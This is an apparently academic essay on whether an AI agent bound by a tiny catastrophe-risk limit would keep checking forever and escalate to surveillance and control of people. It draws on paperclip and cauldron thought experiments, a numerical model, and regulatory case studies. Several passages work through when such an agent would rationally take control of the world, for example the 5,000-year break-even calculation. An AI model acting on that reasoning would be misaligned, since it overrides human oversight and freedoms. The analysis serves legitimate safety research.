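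Both sides have a point, and the answer depends on the decision. A rough estimate is good enough if every plausible value would lead to the same choice. The superforecasters, who were the less worried group in the 2022 tournament, put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%. A reader might think that they were almost certainly wrong, and give their figure only a 1% chance of being right. Even if the reader thought that the risk was otherwise zero, the reader's own estimate would have to be

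0.01 × 0.0038 = 38 in a million.

To stay below one in a million, the reader would have to give the superforecasters' figure less than about a one-in-3,800 chance of being right. Few people could justify being that confident it is wrong, on a subject where well-informed people disagree and nobody has a record of success. So rough numbers can show that a careful person's credence is above a very strict limit, but not how far above.

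With a limit of 1%, the same numbers decide nothing, because the superforecasters' median was below it and the experts' median was above it.

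## Why might an agent given a risk limit never stop?

An agent required to keep the probability of catastrophe below one in a million may find that its own estimate stays above that limit. According to the argument examined here, it would then keep gathering evidence and control forever. That depends on how its designers wrote its goal.

### Counting paperclips

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a very capable AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. The agent is a maximiser, but its score can't rise once it has 32 good paperclips. Bostrom points out that even then it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. It could then run a second set of tests in case the first had gone wrong, and then a third.

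If the agent starts with a 1% doubt about the batch, and each inspection misses a fault 1% of the time, one clean inspection cuts the doubt to about one in 10,000. A second cuts it to about one in a million, and ten cut it to about one in 10²². An eleventh inspection adds almost no value, but that is still more than stopping adds, so a maximiser with no other use for its time inspects again.

This assumes the inspections fail independently. If they all use the same camera, and the camera has a one-in-a-million chance of hiding faults, the doubt can't fall below about one in 100 million. To reduce it further, the agent needs a second camera, a different kind of sensor, or a better theory of how sensors fail, so a very small job could use up a lot of resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book, lists such cases under "infrastructure profusion", in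 which an AI turns most resources into equipment at humanity's expense.

Bostrom limits this claim to cases where further testing has no relevant downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected score. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that people often forget about such downsides. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would likely fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk.

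This is a good objection to the claim that almost any goal leads to hoarding resources. It is weaker against the claim that an agent would keep checking its work, because once the milk has arrived, delay does no harm and the agent may still doubt that it brought the right milk. Gallow also calculates that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, but would not tend to favour acquiring resources. An agent with a risk limit is designed to prefer leaving less to chance.

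A footnote by Bostrom gives a better reason to expect checking to stop. In standard decision theory, information is worth having only if it could change a decision. The paperclip agent keeps inspecting because it could replace a bad paperclip. If it couldn't, another inspection would be worthless. But this argument assumes that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. An agent whose goal is to be sure that a risk is below one in a million does value it, so it could count a test as progress even if the result wouldn't change what it does.

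### Filling a cauldron

In a Disney cartoon, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the broomstick a goal that looks safely limited. The broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise, so a few buckets should be enough.

A maximiser with this goal would still flood the workshop, because no factual claim should get a probability of exactly 0 or 1, a principle known as Cromwell's rule. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by some finite number, so no finite amount of evidence can make the claim certain. The cauldron looks full, but the broomstick's camera or memory might be faulty. If another bucket would raise its credence that the cauldron is full from 99.99% to 99.991%, a maximiser pours another bucket. Arbital describes an endless series of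 plans, each slightly better than the last but taking more effort.

Arbital's remedy is to change the rule for choosing between plans. A satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 can carry out one such plan and then do nothing more. This rule gives it no reason to keep increasing its effort, though it might still choose an excessive plan such as flooding the workshop, which also scores above 0.95.

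*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online post about Bostrom's example, argues that this remedy survives the regress of confidence. The agent can't be certain that it is 95% certain, but it doesn't have to be. A program instructed to stop when its estimate passes 95% will do so whether or not it assesses the estimate's reliability. Premise 2 of the argument, that the agent must keep trying to confirm that it has met its limit, is therefore false of this kind of agent. Its estimate may still be badly wrong, but that won't keep it working.

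### A limit within reach and a limit out of reach

Reaching 95% is easy compared with reaching the 99.9999% that a limit on catastrophe may require. A simple model with invented numbers shows when Arbital's remedy still works.

An agent begins with a 1% credence that a catastrophe will happen, written *r*₀. It can lower this credence by effort, *e*, but some doubt always remains because its whole approach might be mistaken, as the section on endless doubt explained. The remaining doubt is a floor, *f*, of two in a million. After effort *e*, the agent's credence is

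*r*(*e*) = *f* + (*r*₀ − *f*) exp(−*e*).

The exponential term shrinks from 1 towards 0, so each unit of effort closes about 63% of the remaining gap between the credence and the floor.

| Effort | Credence in catastrophe, per million | Reduction from one more unit, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 6,320 |
| 5 | 69 | 43 |
| 7.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 2.003 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.00002 | 0.00001 |

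If the limit is ten in a million, a satisficer stops after about 7.1 units of effort. More effort could cut the risk to nearly a fifth of the limit, but the agent has no reason to continue. If the limit is one in a million, no amount of effort is enough to meet it, so the agent never stops.

A limit of three in a million takes 9.2 units of effort, and a limit of 2.001 in a million takes 16.1. Each tightening looks manageable until the limit reaches the floor, where the required effort becomes infinite, so the agent would get little warning.

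The agent in the model can't meet its limit because the floor on its credence is too high. Cromwell's rule doesn't explain this, since it only rules out a credence of zero, and one in a million is above zero. The broomstick never stops because it is a maximiser, so someone can accept Arbital's whole account of the cauldron and still believe that a careful agent could meet a limit of one in a million.

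### When no option is acceptable

An agent won't necessarily keep trying if the floor is above the limit. If no option meets the limit, all options are equally unacceptable to a satisficer, including idleness, hard work and taking over the world. Unless its designers added a fallback rule, it has no basis for choosing among them, even between a risk of two in a million and a risk of 1%.

A comment under *A Little Puzzle about Termination* sets out a complete rule. If one action reaches the required probability of success, the agent takes it. If several do, it picks one at random, perhaps favouring "do nothing". If none does, it takes the action with the highest probability of success. The commenter warns that this last clause gives an agent below its threshold a reason to turn itself into an optimiser. In the model, the clause would never apply with a limit of ten in a million but would always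 apply with a limit of one in a million. The agent would then behave exactly like a maximiser, increasing its effort from 15 units to 20 and beyond for ever-smaller gains.

Engineers have good reasons to tell a system to make a risk as small as possible. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of doing this for controllers that repeatedly predict the next few moments and choose the best response, as a self-driving car might. A common type of controller accepts any plan whose chance of breaking a safety constraint is below a set figure. In a bad enough situation no plan qualifies, and the calculation has no solution. Brüdigam and colleagues also think that limiting the chance of a violation is not enough when safety is critical, and that a controller should make it as small as possible. Their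 method minimizes that chance first and considers other objectives only afterwards.

This rule is harmless in a car, whose controller can brake or steer but can't keep pedestrians off the road. One of its few options has the lowest risk, and the controller takes it. The agent in the model has no lowest-risk option, because more effort always lowers the risk further, so getting "as close as possible" means making as much effort as it can.

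Putting safety strictly first also removes the trade-offs that Gallow relied on, because the agent would sacrifice any amount of another goal for any reduction in risk, however small. An agent that weighed such sacrifices against risk would stop. If it valued a unit of effort as highly as a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, it would stop at about 9.2 units, with a risk of three in a million.

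But the cost of effort may keep falling. Bostrom expects that better technology would keep making resources cheaper for a very advanced AI, so it might go on improving its safeguards indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns. In the model, each thousandfold fall in cost adds about 6.9 units of effort before the agent stops. Cost therefore stops the agent permanently only if it eventually stops falling.

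Premise 2 therefore depends on the agent's design. It holds if the fallback rule is to get as close to the target as possible, and fails if the rule is, for example, to report the problem to a person and wait. ("What would let the search for assurance stop?" discusses such designs.) Designers are likely to be drawn to the first rule, because an agent that gave up on safety whenever it couldn't reach its target would be alarming too.

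An agent that isn't a maximiser might also never stop searching. The floor reflects the agent's present doubt about its methods, and better evidence could lower it. If each research project cut the floor by a quarter, it would go from 2 in a million to 1.5, then 1.1, then 0.84, and after the third project the agent could meet its limit and stop. But the projects might instead have diminishing returns, with each lowering the floor by half as much as the one before. The floor would then go from 2 to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, and always stay above 1.

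After the first project, the floor is 1.5 in both cases, so the agent can't tell which case it is in. It can always reasonably hope that the next study will settle the matter, and in the second case every study makes some progress. A government ministry could get stuck the same way.

### Why effort becomes control

According to premise 3, the agent's effort would include watching people and controlling what they do, as well as study. Study alone would use a lot of resources but would not be sinister. The agent would go further because it can't expect study alone to lower its credence in catastrophe.

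Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that one of 1,000 laboratories is secretly making a pathogen that will cause a catastrophe. If it inspects them all perfectly, there is a 99% chance that it finds nothing and its credence in the catastrophe drops to zero, and a 1% chance that it finds the pathogen and its credence rises to 100%, unless it can prevent the catastrophe. On average, its credence after the inspection is still 1%. This holds for any evidence if the agent updates by Bayes' theorem, because an agent that expected its credence to fall on average should already have lowered it.

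The agent can expect a lower risk only if it can change something. If it can shut down a guilty laboratory, inspection reduces the risk to zero, but so does shutting down all 1,000 without inspecting any. If inspectors miss 10% of secret projects, inspection leaves a risk of 0.1%, so an agent judged only on its credence in catastrophe would prefer to close every laboratory.

Uncertainty about people is especially hard to reduce by study. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead, but people can hide what they are doing, and many haven't yet decided what they will do next year. Restricting their choices removes uncertainty that studying them can't. This doesn't work for every danger. If the last two in a million of the estimated risk came from doubt about the physics of strangelets, filming the world's population would not reduce it.

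*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) examines how much control some dangers might require. It considers what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can make states cooperate, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

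Bostrom sets no numerical limit on the risk, but a limit of one in a million would be very demanding. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which means over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If 8,000 people could each destroy civilisation alone and each tried once, keeping the total chance of success below that limit would require the police to miss no more than one attempt in eight billion.

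Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and a factor of two covers only a tenth of a range of three orders of magnitude.

Bostrom illustrates how very effective policing might work with a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would stream continuously to AI systems, which would alert human officers to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He also mentions that frightened states might lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. After a few such attacks, he says, the public might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter.

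For an agent with a risk limit of one in a million, a rule of acting on 1% suspicions would be far too lenient. If one person could destroy civilisation, leaving free a single person with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so would use up the whole limit. The agent would have to act on far weaker suspicions and against far more people.

The agent might also have to act before anyone had identified a danger. Bostrom points out that a surveillance system would take years to build, but a new threat could come with only hours or days of warning. States might therefore need to have the system ready in advance, even if they didn't fully switch it on. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky.

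### Objections to control

Bostrom says he is giving one reason in favour of such powers, not an overall verdict on them. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on an online forum, nevertheless treats worldwide surveillance as his recommendation, and several commenters objected that he only analyses it. If the essay misreads him, the mistake is understandable, because Bostrom's summary for policymakers says that a general ability to deal with such inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

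The essay argues that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Cheap vaccines or protective equipment could stop a man-made pandemic without it, and a government with total surveillance might not use it for that purpose, or might even start a pandemic to stay in power. One commenter replied that Bostrom is discussing technologies that devastate civilisation by default, which assumes that vaccines and equipment have failed. This reply defends the claim that surveillance is necessary, but only for technologies that fit the definition, and nobody knows whether there will be any. It doesn't address the worry about how governments would use surveillance.

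In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to treating risks as threats. They define a threat as a direct cause of harm, such as an approaching army, and a risk as a condition that makes future harm possible. A state can defeat an army, but there will always be more conditions that make harm possible, so a state that tries to secure itself against all of them has no natural stopping point. They fear a "total risk-security" that spreads into everything, run by a global elite in the name of humanity. Their argument resembles the one examined here, but it concerns governments rather than machines. It explains how control could grow without limit, but whether it does is a historical question.

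Control can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes that repression creates some of the people Bostrom fears. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If tighter surveillance cut the share of attacks that the police missed from 1% to 0.5% but tripled the number of attempts, successful attacks would rise by half. An agent that only wanted to minimise the risk would then have a reason to stop tightening surveillance.

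This objection matters because the model above assumes that more effort always lowers the risk. If Ćirković is right, the risk falls to a minimum at some level of surveillance and then rises. But his main illustration is a novel, and nobody has measured the effect. An agent that had reached the level of surveillance that minimizes risk might also turn to methods that don't depend on people's consent, such as removing the materials an attacker would need. Ćirković would start by mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them.

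*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, another forum essay, rejects worldwide surveillance because it could lead to totalitarianism, perhaps permanently. Most people would consider this a serious harm, but it affects the decisions of an agent with a risk limit only if the limit covers it. If the limit covers only extinction, a permanent dictatorship that keeps everyone alive counts as a success. If it also covers the permanent loss of human freedom, the agent must count its own rule as a catastrophe, which puts a direct check on premise 3.

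### Would a deadline help?

A deadline should make an agent stop checking, because information that can't change a decision has no value. An agent told to make a million paperclips today has either succeeded or failed by midnight, and counting them tomorrow can't change its score. It also has little time to build anything large, and *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile. An instruction to act "as soon as possible", as in Gallow's milk example, doesn't have the same effect, because it sets no time after which checking becomes pointless.

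But a deadline doesn't limit how hard an agent works in the time it has. The broomstick had to finish by 1 p.m. and could still flood the workshop before then. Arbital adds that nothing in the broomstick's goal would stop it from destroying the world afterwards.

An agent that must make ten million paperclips every year has a reason to leave the world alone, although a repeating goal seems to be a harder case because there is always another deadline. If the agent seized the planet to recount this year's paperclips, people might fight back and end production for good. After thousands of recounts, the chance of a mistake in the total would be much smaller than the chance of losing that fight.

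This reasoning works for an agent making paperclips, but it may fail for one that must prevent a catastrophe permanently. After thousands of checks, the paperclip agent has only a tiny doubt about its count, while the other agent may still face a real danger every year. Suppose the catastrophe has a two-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The agent could remove that risk by taking control of the world, but the attempt has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe.

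If the agent cares only about the coming year, taking control is 5,000 times more dangerous than doing nothing. Over 1,000 years the danger of doing nothing adds up to 0.2%, so the agent should still leave humanity alone. Over 10,000 years it adds up to 2%, and taking control would halve the total risk. The risks are equal at about 5,000 years. If an attempt to take control had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, they would be equal at 50 years. A more capable agent could therefore have a reason to take control even if it cared about a much shorter period.

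A separate limit for each year doesn't avoid this choice. An agent that cares about every year's limit has a long horizon, so the same calculation applies. An agent that cares only about the current year has no reason to seize control for the sake of later years, but it also has no reason to protect them. It could meet this year's limit by locking a deadly virus in a freezer that will fail next January. People usually want to prevent a catastrophe for good, and a deadline short enough to restrain the agent leaves out most of that goal.

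## What have institutions done when safety could not be proved?

Governments, regulators and courts often face dangers that nobody can rule out. If the argument examined here applies to them, their demands for evidence and control should keep growing. Some institutions' demands did grow, but others' stopped at a fixed point. Because the seven cases below were picked for their relevance, they can show what has limited such demands but not how often the demands grow unchecked.

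### Proving that Iraq had no weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place in the meantime. In *An Update on Inspection*, a speech he gave as chief weapons inspector, Blix (2003) said Iraq had to hand over any remaining weapons for destruction or provide "credible evidence about the absence of any such items".

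By 1999, inspectors had accounted for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles that Iraq had imported, and had dealt with more than 88,000 chemical munitions. A UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim then reviewed what was left to do. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that most of the banned programmes were gone and that further investigation might be reaching diminishing returns. The panel accepted that "some uncertainty is inevitable" when inspectors try to prove that a whole country is hiding nothing. It called the amount of uncertainty to accept a "policy judgement", but the Security Council never set an amount.

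The panel also thought that the more questions Iraq left open, the more intrusive the monitoring would have to be, as we would expect from premise 3. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the panel wanted a system "if anything, more intrusive" than the previous one.

Some of that doubt probably could not be removed. Iraq said it had used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an air force document recorded 13,000. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, containing about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. When inspectors asked for more records, Iraqi officials often replied that there were none. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration, but Blix found that most of it reprinted earlier documents and that it seemed to settle none of the open questions.

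The demands ended in March 2003 with an American-led invasion. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reported that Blix afterwards warned against assuming either that missing weapons still existed or that the programmes had ended. American-led investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and found only old, leftover munitions.

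The demands grew partly because it is difficult to prove a negative, but also because Iraq had concealed the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995, which gave the inspectors good reason to be suspicious. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors. The world believed South Africa even though it, too, could not strictly prove that it had hidden nothing.

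Even in Iraq, the demands stopped growing for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency still had unanswered questions in 1999, but it was satisfied that it understood the programme and ready to move on to long-term monitoring. It designed that monitoring on the assumption that Iraq still knew how to build a bomb. Such monitoring was easier for nuclear weapons, which need rare materials, than for biological ones, which Iraq could have made quickly with simple equipment that also had civilian uses.

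### Acting on a 1% chance

In his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind describes a briefing in November 2001 about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

Under this rule, officials clear suspects only when the probability of guilt falls below 1%. If officials are initially 20% sure that a report is true, they need evidence about 25 times as likely if the report is false as if it is true to clear the suspect. With a limit of one in a million, that ratio would have to be about 250,000. If officials received 500 unrelated reports, each with a 1% chance of being true, they would have to act on all 500, although only about five would be true.

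The United States did not follow the rule consistently. It invaded Iraq, but not Pakistan, where the scientists came from, or North Korea, which tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Costs, alliances and the danger of a larger war must also have affected its choices. The doctrine was a reported remark and never a formal policy, so it is hard to say how much it influenced any decision.

### Traces of carcinogens

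The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress added similar clauses for colourings in 1960 and for drugs given to farm animals in 1968 (Merrill, 1988, *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*).

In 1960 the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, justified this strictness to Congress by saying that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a substance that causes cancer. But the clause covered more and more substances as scientists identified more carcinogens. The number of known human carcinogens rose from four in 1958 to 37 in 1978, by which time more than 500 substances were known to cause cancer in animals, according to industry figures cited in the federal appeals court ruling *Public Citizen v. Young* (Williams, 1987).

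Farmers could give animals a drug that causes cancer if "no residue" of it would be found in the food, but no test can show that there is none at all. Cooper (1985), a former chief counsel of the FDA, points out in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that if the law had required proof of zero residue, nobody could ever have used the exception. The tests also kept improving. Hutt (1985), in *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation*, judged that analytical chemistry had advanced more in 35 years than in the previous 2,000. The same drug could therefore pass one year and fail a few years later.

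In 1977 the FDA moved to ban a plastic bottle even though tests had found no trace of a suspected carcinogen leaking into the drink. The tests could only detect ten parts per billion or more, and the agency calculated from an earlier design that smaller amounts must be leaking. The law didn't let it consider that plastic bottles injure fewer people than glass ones. Two years later, an appeals court told the agency that it could ignore leakage too small to matter.

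The FDA was already developing its own rule for when to stop looking for residues. During the 1970s it proposed that a test need only detect an amount that would give a person a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. The agency would not look for smaller amounts, though they might be present. The *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule* of December 1987 adopted the one-in-a-million figure, citing a "clear consensus" that such risks were insignificant.

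Directly confirming that a risk is below one in a million would take about three million animals with no tumours, by the rule of three. Toxicologists instead give high doses to a few hundred animals and extrapolate downwards. For example, if 100 milligrams a day causes tumours in 10% of rats, a straight line down to zero gives a risk of one in a million at a thousandth of a milligram a day. The method is meant to overestimate the risk. Even if the estimate were exactly right and all 240 million Americans of the time had been exposed, there would have been three or four extra cancers a year.

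This limit is procedural, because a substance passes if the approved calculation gives a low enough number. The FDA had begun to consider whether the risk from a carcinogen was large enough to matter, rather than only whether the carcinogen was present. In 1980, for instance, it approved a hair dye containing lead, which causes cancer in animals. Each use put about half a microgram of lead into the body, while a person's blood normally contains at least 35 micrograms.

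In 1986 the FDA used the same reasoning to approve two cosmetic dyes, whose estimated lifetime cancer risks were at most one in 19 billion and one in nine million. A consumer group sued, and the court overturned the approvals. Judge Williams agreed that the risks were trivial, since eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days would be riskier than using either dye. But Congress had made no exception for trivial risks, so the court could not make one. Williams also warned that the ban could make people less safe, because a manufacturer might swap a dye with a tiny cancer risk for one that was more dangerous in some other way.

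Congress stepped in when the clause threatened products people wanted. In 1977 it blocked a ban on saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener sold in the United States. In 1996 it removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty of no harm", as the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains. According to the campaign group EWG's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, officials had long interpreted that phrase as a one-in-a-million risk.

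According to FoodReview, the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that strictly applying the Delaney Clause would remove about 55% of the cancer risk from pesticides in food, while a negligible-risk rule would remove 98%. The clause would remove less because some of the risk came from foods it didn't cover, so these figures don't show that a looser limit is safer in itself.

The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew approval for the food dye Red No. 3 because high doses cause cancer in male rats, through a mechanism that does not occur in humans (FDA, 2025). The agency said the evidence did not support claims that the dye endangers people, but the law required it to withdraw approval. In November 2026 it withdrew approval for a solvent in the ink used to mark fruit and vegetables (Food Safety Magazine, *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals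 Used in Food Color Additives*).

The clause has come to cover more substances over nearly 70 years, but in each case it only requires the FDA to refuse one use of one substance. Because the FDA doesn't have to eliminate cancer, it has no reason to monitor what people eat at home.

### Weighing the cost of more safety

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of a coal mine's roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

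Suppose a factory has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people, and a new valve would halve that chance for 40 years. The valve would prevent 0.02 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. If a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the factory must buy the valve unless it costs more than £400,000.

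An employer accused of doing too little has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This is a heavy burden, but the employer can meet it with evidence about costs and doesn't have to prove that an accident won't happen.

The rule limits precautions much less when the possible loss is enormous. In a population of eight billion, reducing the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, which would justify spending up to £160 million with the same figures. Precautions against extinction could therefore continue for a very long time before their cost became grossly disproportionate.

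### Certifying aircraft software

Aircraft makers cannot test software for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators therefore accept evidence about how the makers developed it. The main standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as showing that every requirement has a test. Thirty of these need an independent check. Meeting all 71 does not establish a failure rate, but it gives the manufacturer a point at which to stop.

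Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers who do without a failure rate for software can put their effort in the wrong place. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. Part C fails once in 100,000 times and the backup once in 100. Analysts often give the program an absurdly low failure rate, which makes C look like the main danger. But if the program fails once in 100 times, it and its backup will fail together once in 10,000 times, ten times as often as C. Engineers who improved C would be working on the wrong part, and could not be sure they had met the ALARP standard, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

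Completing the list also doesn't help if the requirements are wrong. The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes broadly did what its designers had specified.

### Asking courts to stop a collider

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked courts in several countries to stop it. Courts can halt an activity that endangers lives, and they have sometimes applied a very strict standard. Johnson quotes a 1946 American ruling, about coal mining beneath a railway, that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Under that standard, a court would have had to stop the collider unless someone proved the risk was zero.

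No court required proof that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. In 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed one suit because the United States had paid too small a share of the collider's cost for the relevant environmental law to apply. An appeals court upheld the result in 2010, finding that the opponents had shown only a speculative fear. It added that because CERN ran the collider, the American government's failure to write an environmental report would not be the cause of any destruction of the Earth. Germany's Constitutional Court also refused to intervene that year. It required a coherent account of how the damage would occur, and general distrust of established physics was not enough.

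These courts put the burden of proof on the opponents, so the lack of proof favoured the collider. This limited the demands effectively, but it would have done so even if the collider had been dangerous, because the American courts never decided whether the physics was right.

Johnson doubts that courts could have settled the matter by relying on experts, because about half of the world's particle physicists come to CERN for their research and most of the others know them. CERN told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small, which made it harder for critics to argue that the risk was too high. Johnson suggests that judges assess what they can understand, such as whether the reviewers' careers depend on the project and how complicated the safety argument is. Such an assessment could reveal a reason for distrust, though reviewers whose careers depend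 on the project can still be right.

### What stopped the demands?

| Case | What someone had to show | What stopped the demands |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | That it had no banned weapons left | An invasion |
| One percent doctrine | That a threat was less than 1% likely | No formal rule |
| Delaney Clause | That an additive does not cause cancer | Congress, for some products |
| Negligible cancer risk | That a calculated risk is below one in a million | Meeting the figure |
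| British safety law | That further precautions would cost far too much | Cost |
| Aircraft software | That the developer met every objective | Completing the list |
| Large Hadron Collider | That there was a credible danger | Dismissal by the courts |

Nobody could prove safety in any of these cases, but only some of the demands kept growing, so demands don't become unlimited just because proof is impossible. Whether they do also depends on who has to prove what. Manufacturers could meet a calculated limit or complete a list of objectives, but Iraq had to show that nothing remained, and nobody had said how much evidence would be enough.

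The benefits people would lose from a ban affected decisions even where the law didn't mention them. Congress protected saccharin because many people wanted it, but was willing to ban colourings, which Congressman Delaney said had no value except "so-called eye appeal".

A deadline forced a decision about Iraq, but it did not remove the doubt or improve the decision. After 60 days of renewed inspections, Blix reported that he could not confirm either that Iraq possessed banned weapons or that it had none. The invasion began less than two months later. Whether a deadline restrains an institution depends on what the institution will do if it is still unsure when time runs out.

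Rival interests put opposing pressures on institutions. Frey, reporting on a policy forum about the inspections in Iraq, describes pressure on the inspectors to close files too early, while the American government later pressed for war. Outside review was also unpredictable. The same appeals court told the FDA to be less strict about plastic bottles in 1979 and stricter about dyes in 1987.

### Would an agent with one goal face the same limits?

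Most of these limits might not apply to a powerful AI system with a single goal. Institutions limit what they spend on reducing a risk because the money could pay for something else that people want. An agent that cared only about that risk would have no such reason to stop, as the previous section explained, and under the British rule cost would limit it only until technology became cheaper.

Whether rival interests and outside review can restrain an institution also depends on its power. The FDA obeyed the court because it had to, and Congress could change the law when the results became unpopular. An agent that could ignore courts and legislatures would obey them only if it wanted to. Governments, companies or other AI systems might still effectively oppose a less powerful agent, so how much an agent differs from the FDA in this respect depends on how much control it has already gained.

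Under the Delaney Clause, restraint also came from within the FDA. The clause required the agency to accept no risk at all, but officials spent more than a decade looking for ways around it because they thought applying it literally would be absurd. They could think so because they cared about things besides preventing cancer. An agent whose only goal was to keep a risk below a limit would have no such reason to look for an exception.

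## What would let the search for assurance stop?

An agent with a single goal lacks the other concerns that restrained the FDA, so it needs a different reason to stop checking. The usual rule in decision theory is to stop when the next check is expected to prevent less loss than it causes.

### When a check is worth its cost

The value of information is the expected benefit of a check, which depends on what the agent would do after each possible result. Suppose a planned experiment is expected to save 100 lives through medical advances, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is eight lives, so the laboratory should go ahead.

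Before deciding, the laboratory could run a test that detects 90% of real dangers but gives a false alarm 10% of the time. An alarm would raise the chance of catastrophe to about nine in a billion, or 72 expected deaths. That is still fewer than 100, so the laboratory would go ahead anyway and the test would be worthless. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, an alarm would mean about 720 expected deaths, and the laboratory would cancel. On average, the test would then save 7.2 lives and lose one through false alarms, a net gain of 6.2.

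The same test can become worthless again if the danger looks greater. With a starting risk of one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 and the laboratory should cancel. Even a clean result would leave about 800 expected deaths, so the test could not change the decision.

Other checks reduce the risk directly, because the agent can repair the faults it finds. Suppose the risk to the same eight billion people starts at one in a million, and each inspection costs £10 million and removes 1% of the remaining risk. The first inspection saves 80 lives on average. If saving a life is worth £2 million, the agent should stop after 276 inspections, having spent £2.8 billion. If counting future generations multiplies the lives at stake by a thousand, it should stop after 964.

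The number of lives at stake can make a much bigger difference than this. If the *n*th inspection saved 80/*n* lives, the agent would stop after 16 inspections. With a thousand times as many lives to protect, it would stop after 16,000.

This rule always ends the search after a finite number of checks, as long as the cost of each check stays the same while its benefit shrinks towards zero. But the stopping point does not depend on the risk threshold. The agent that makes 276 inspections stops with a risk of about 6 in 100 million, whether its limit was one in a million or one in a billion.

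### Deciding how long to deliberate

Working out the value of a check also takes effort, and so does working out whether that effort is worthwhile. Savage, who had earlier objected to endless hierarchies of probability, pointed out in 1967 that expected utility theory requires a person betting on a distant digit of π to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether a theory could account for the effort of thinking without paradox.

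In *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*, Lipman (1991) imagines a choice between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The chooser could guess or try to work out the answer, but may not know how hard the calculation is. A book of algorithms might help, but then the chooser has to decide whether to buy it, and each new way of settling a doubt raises further doubts.

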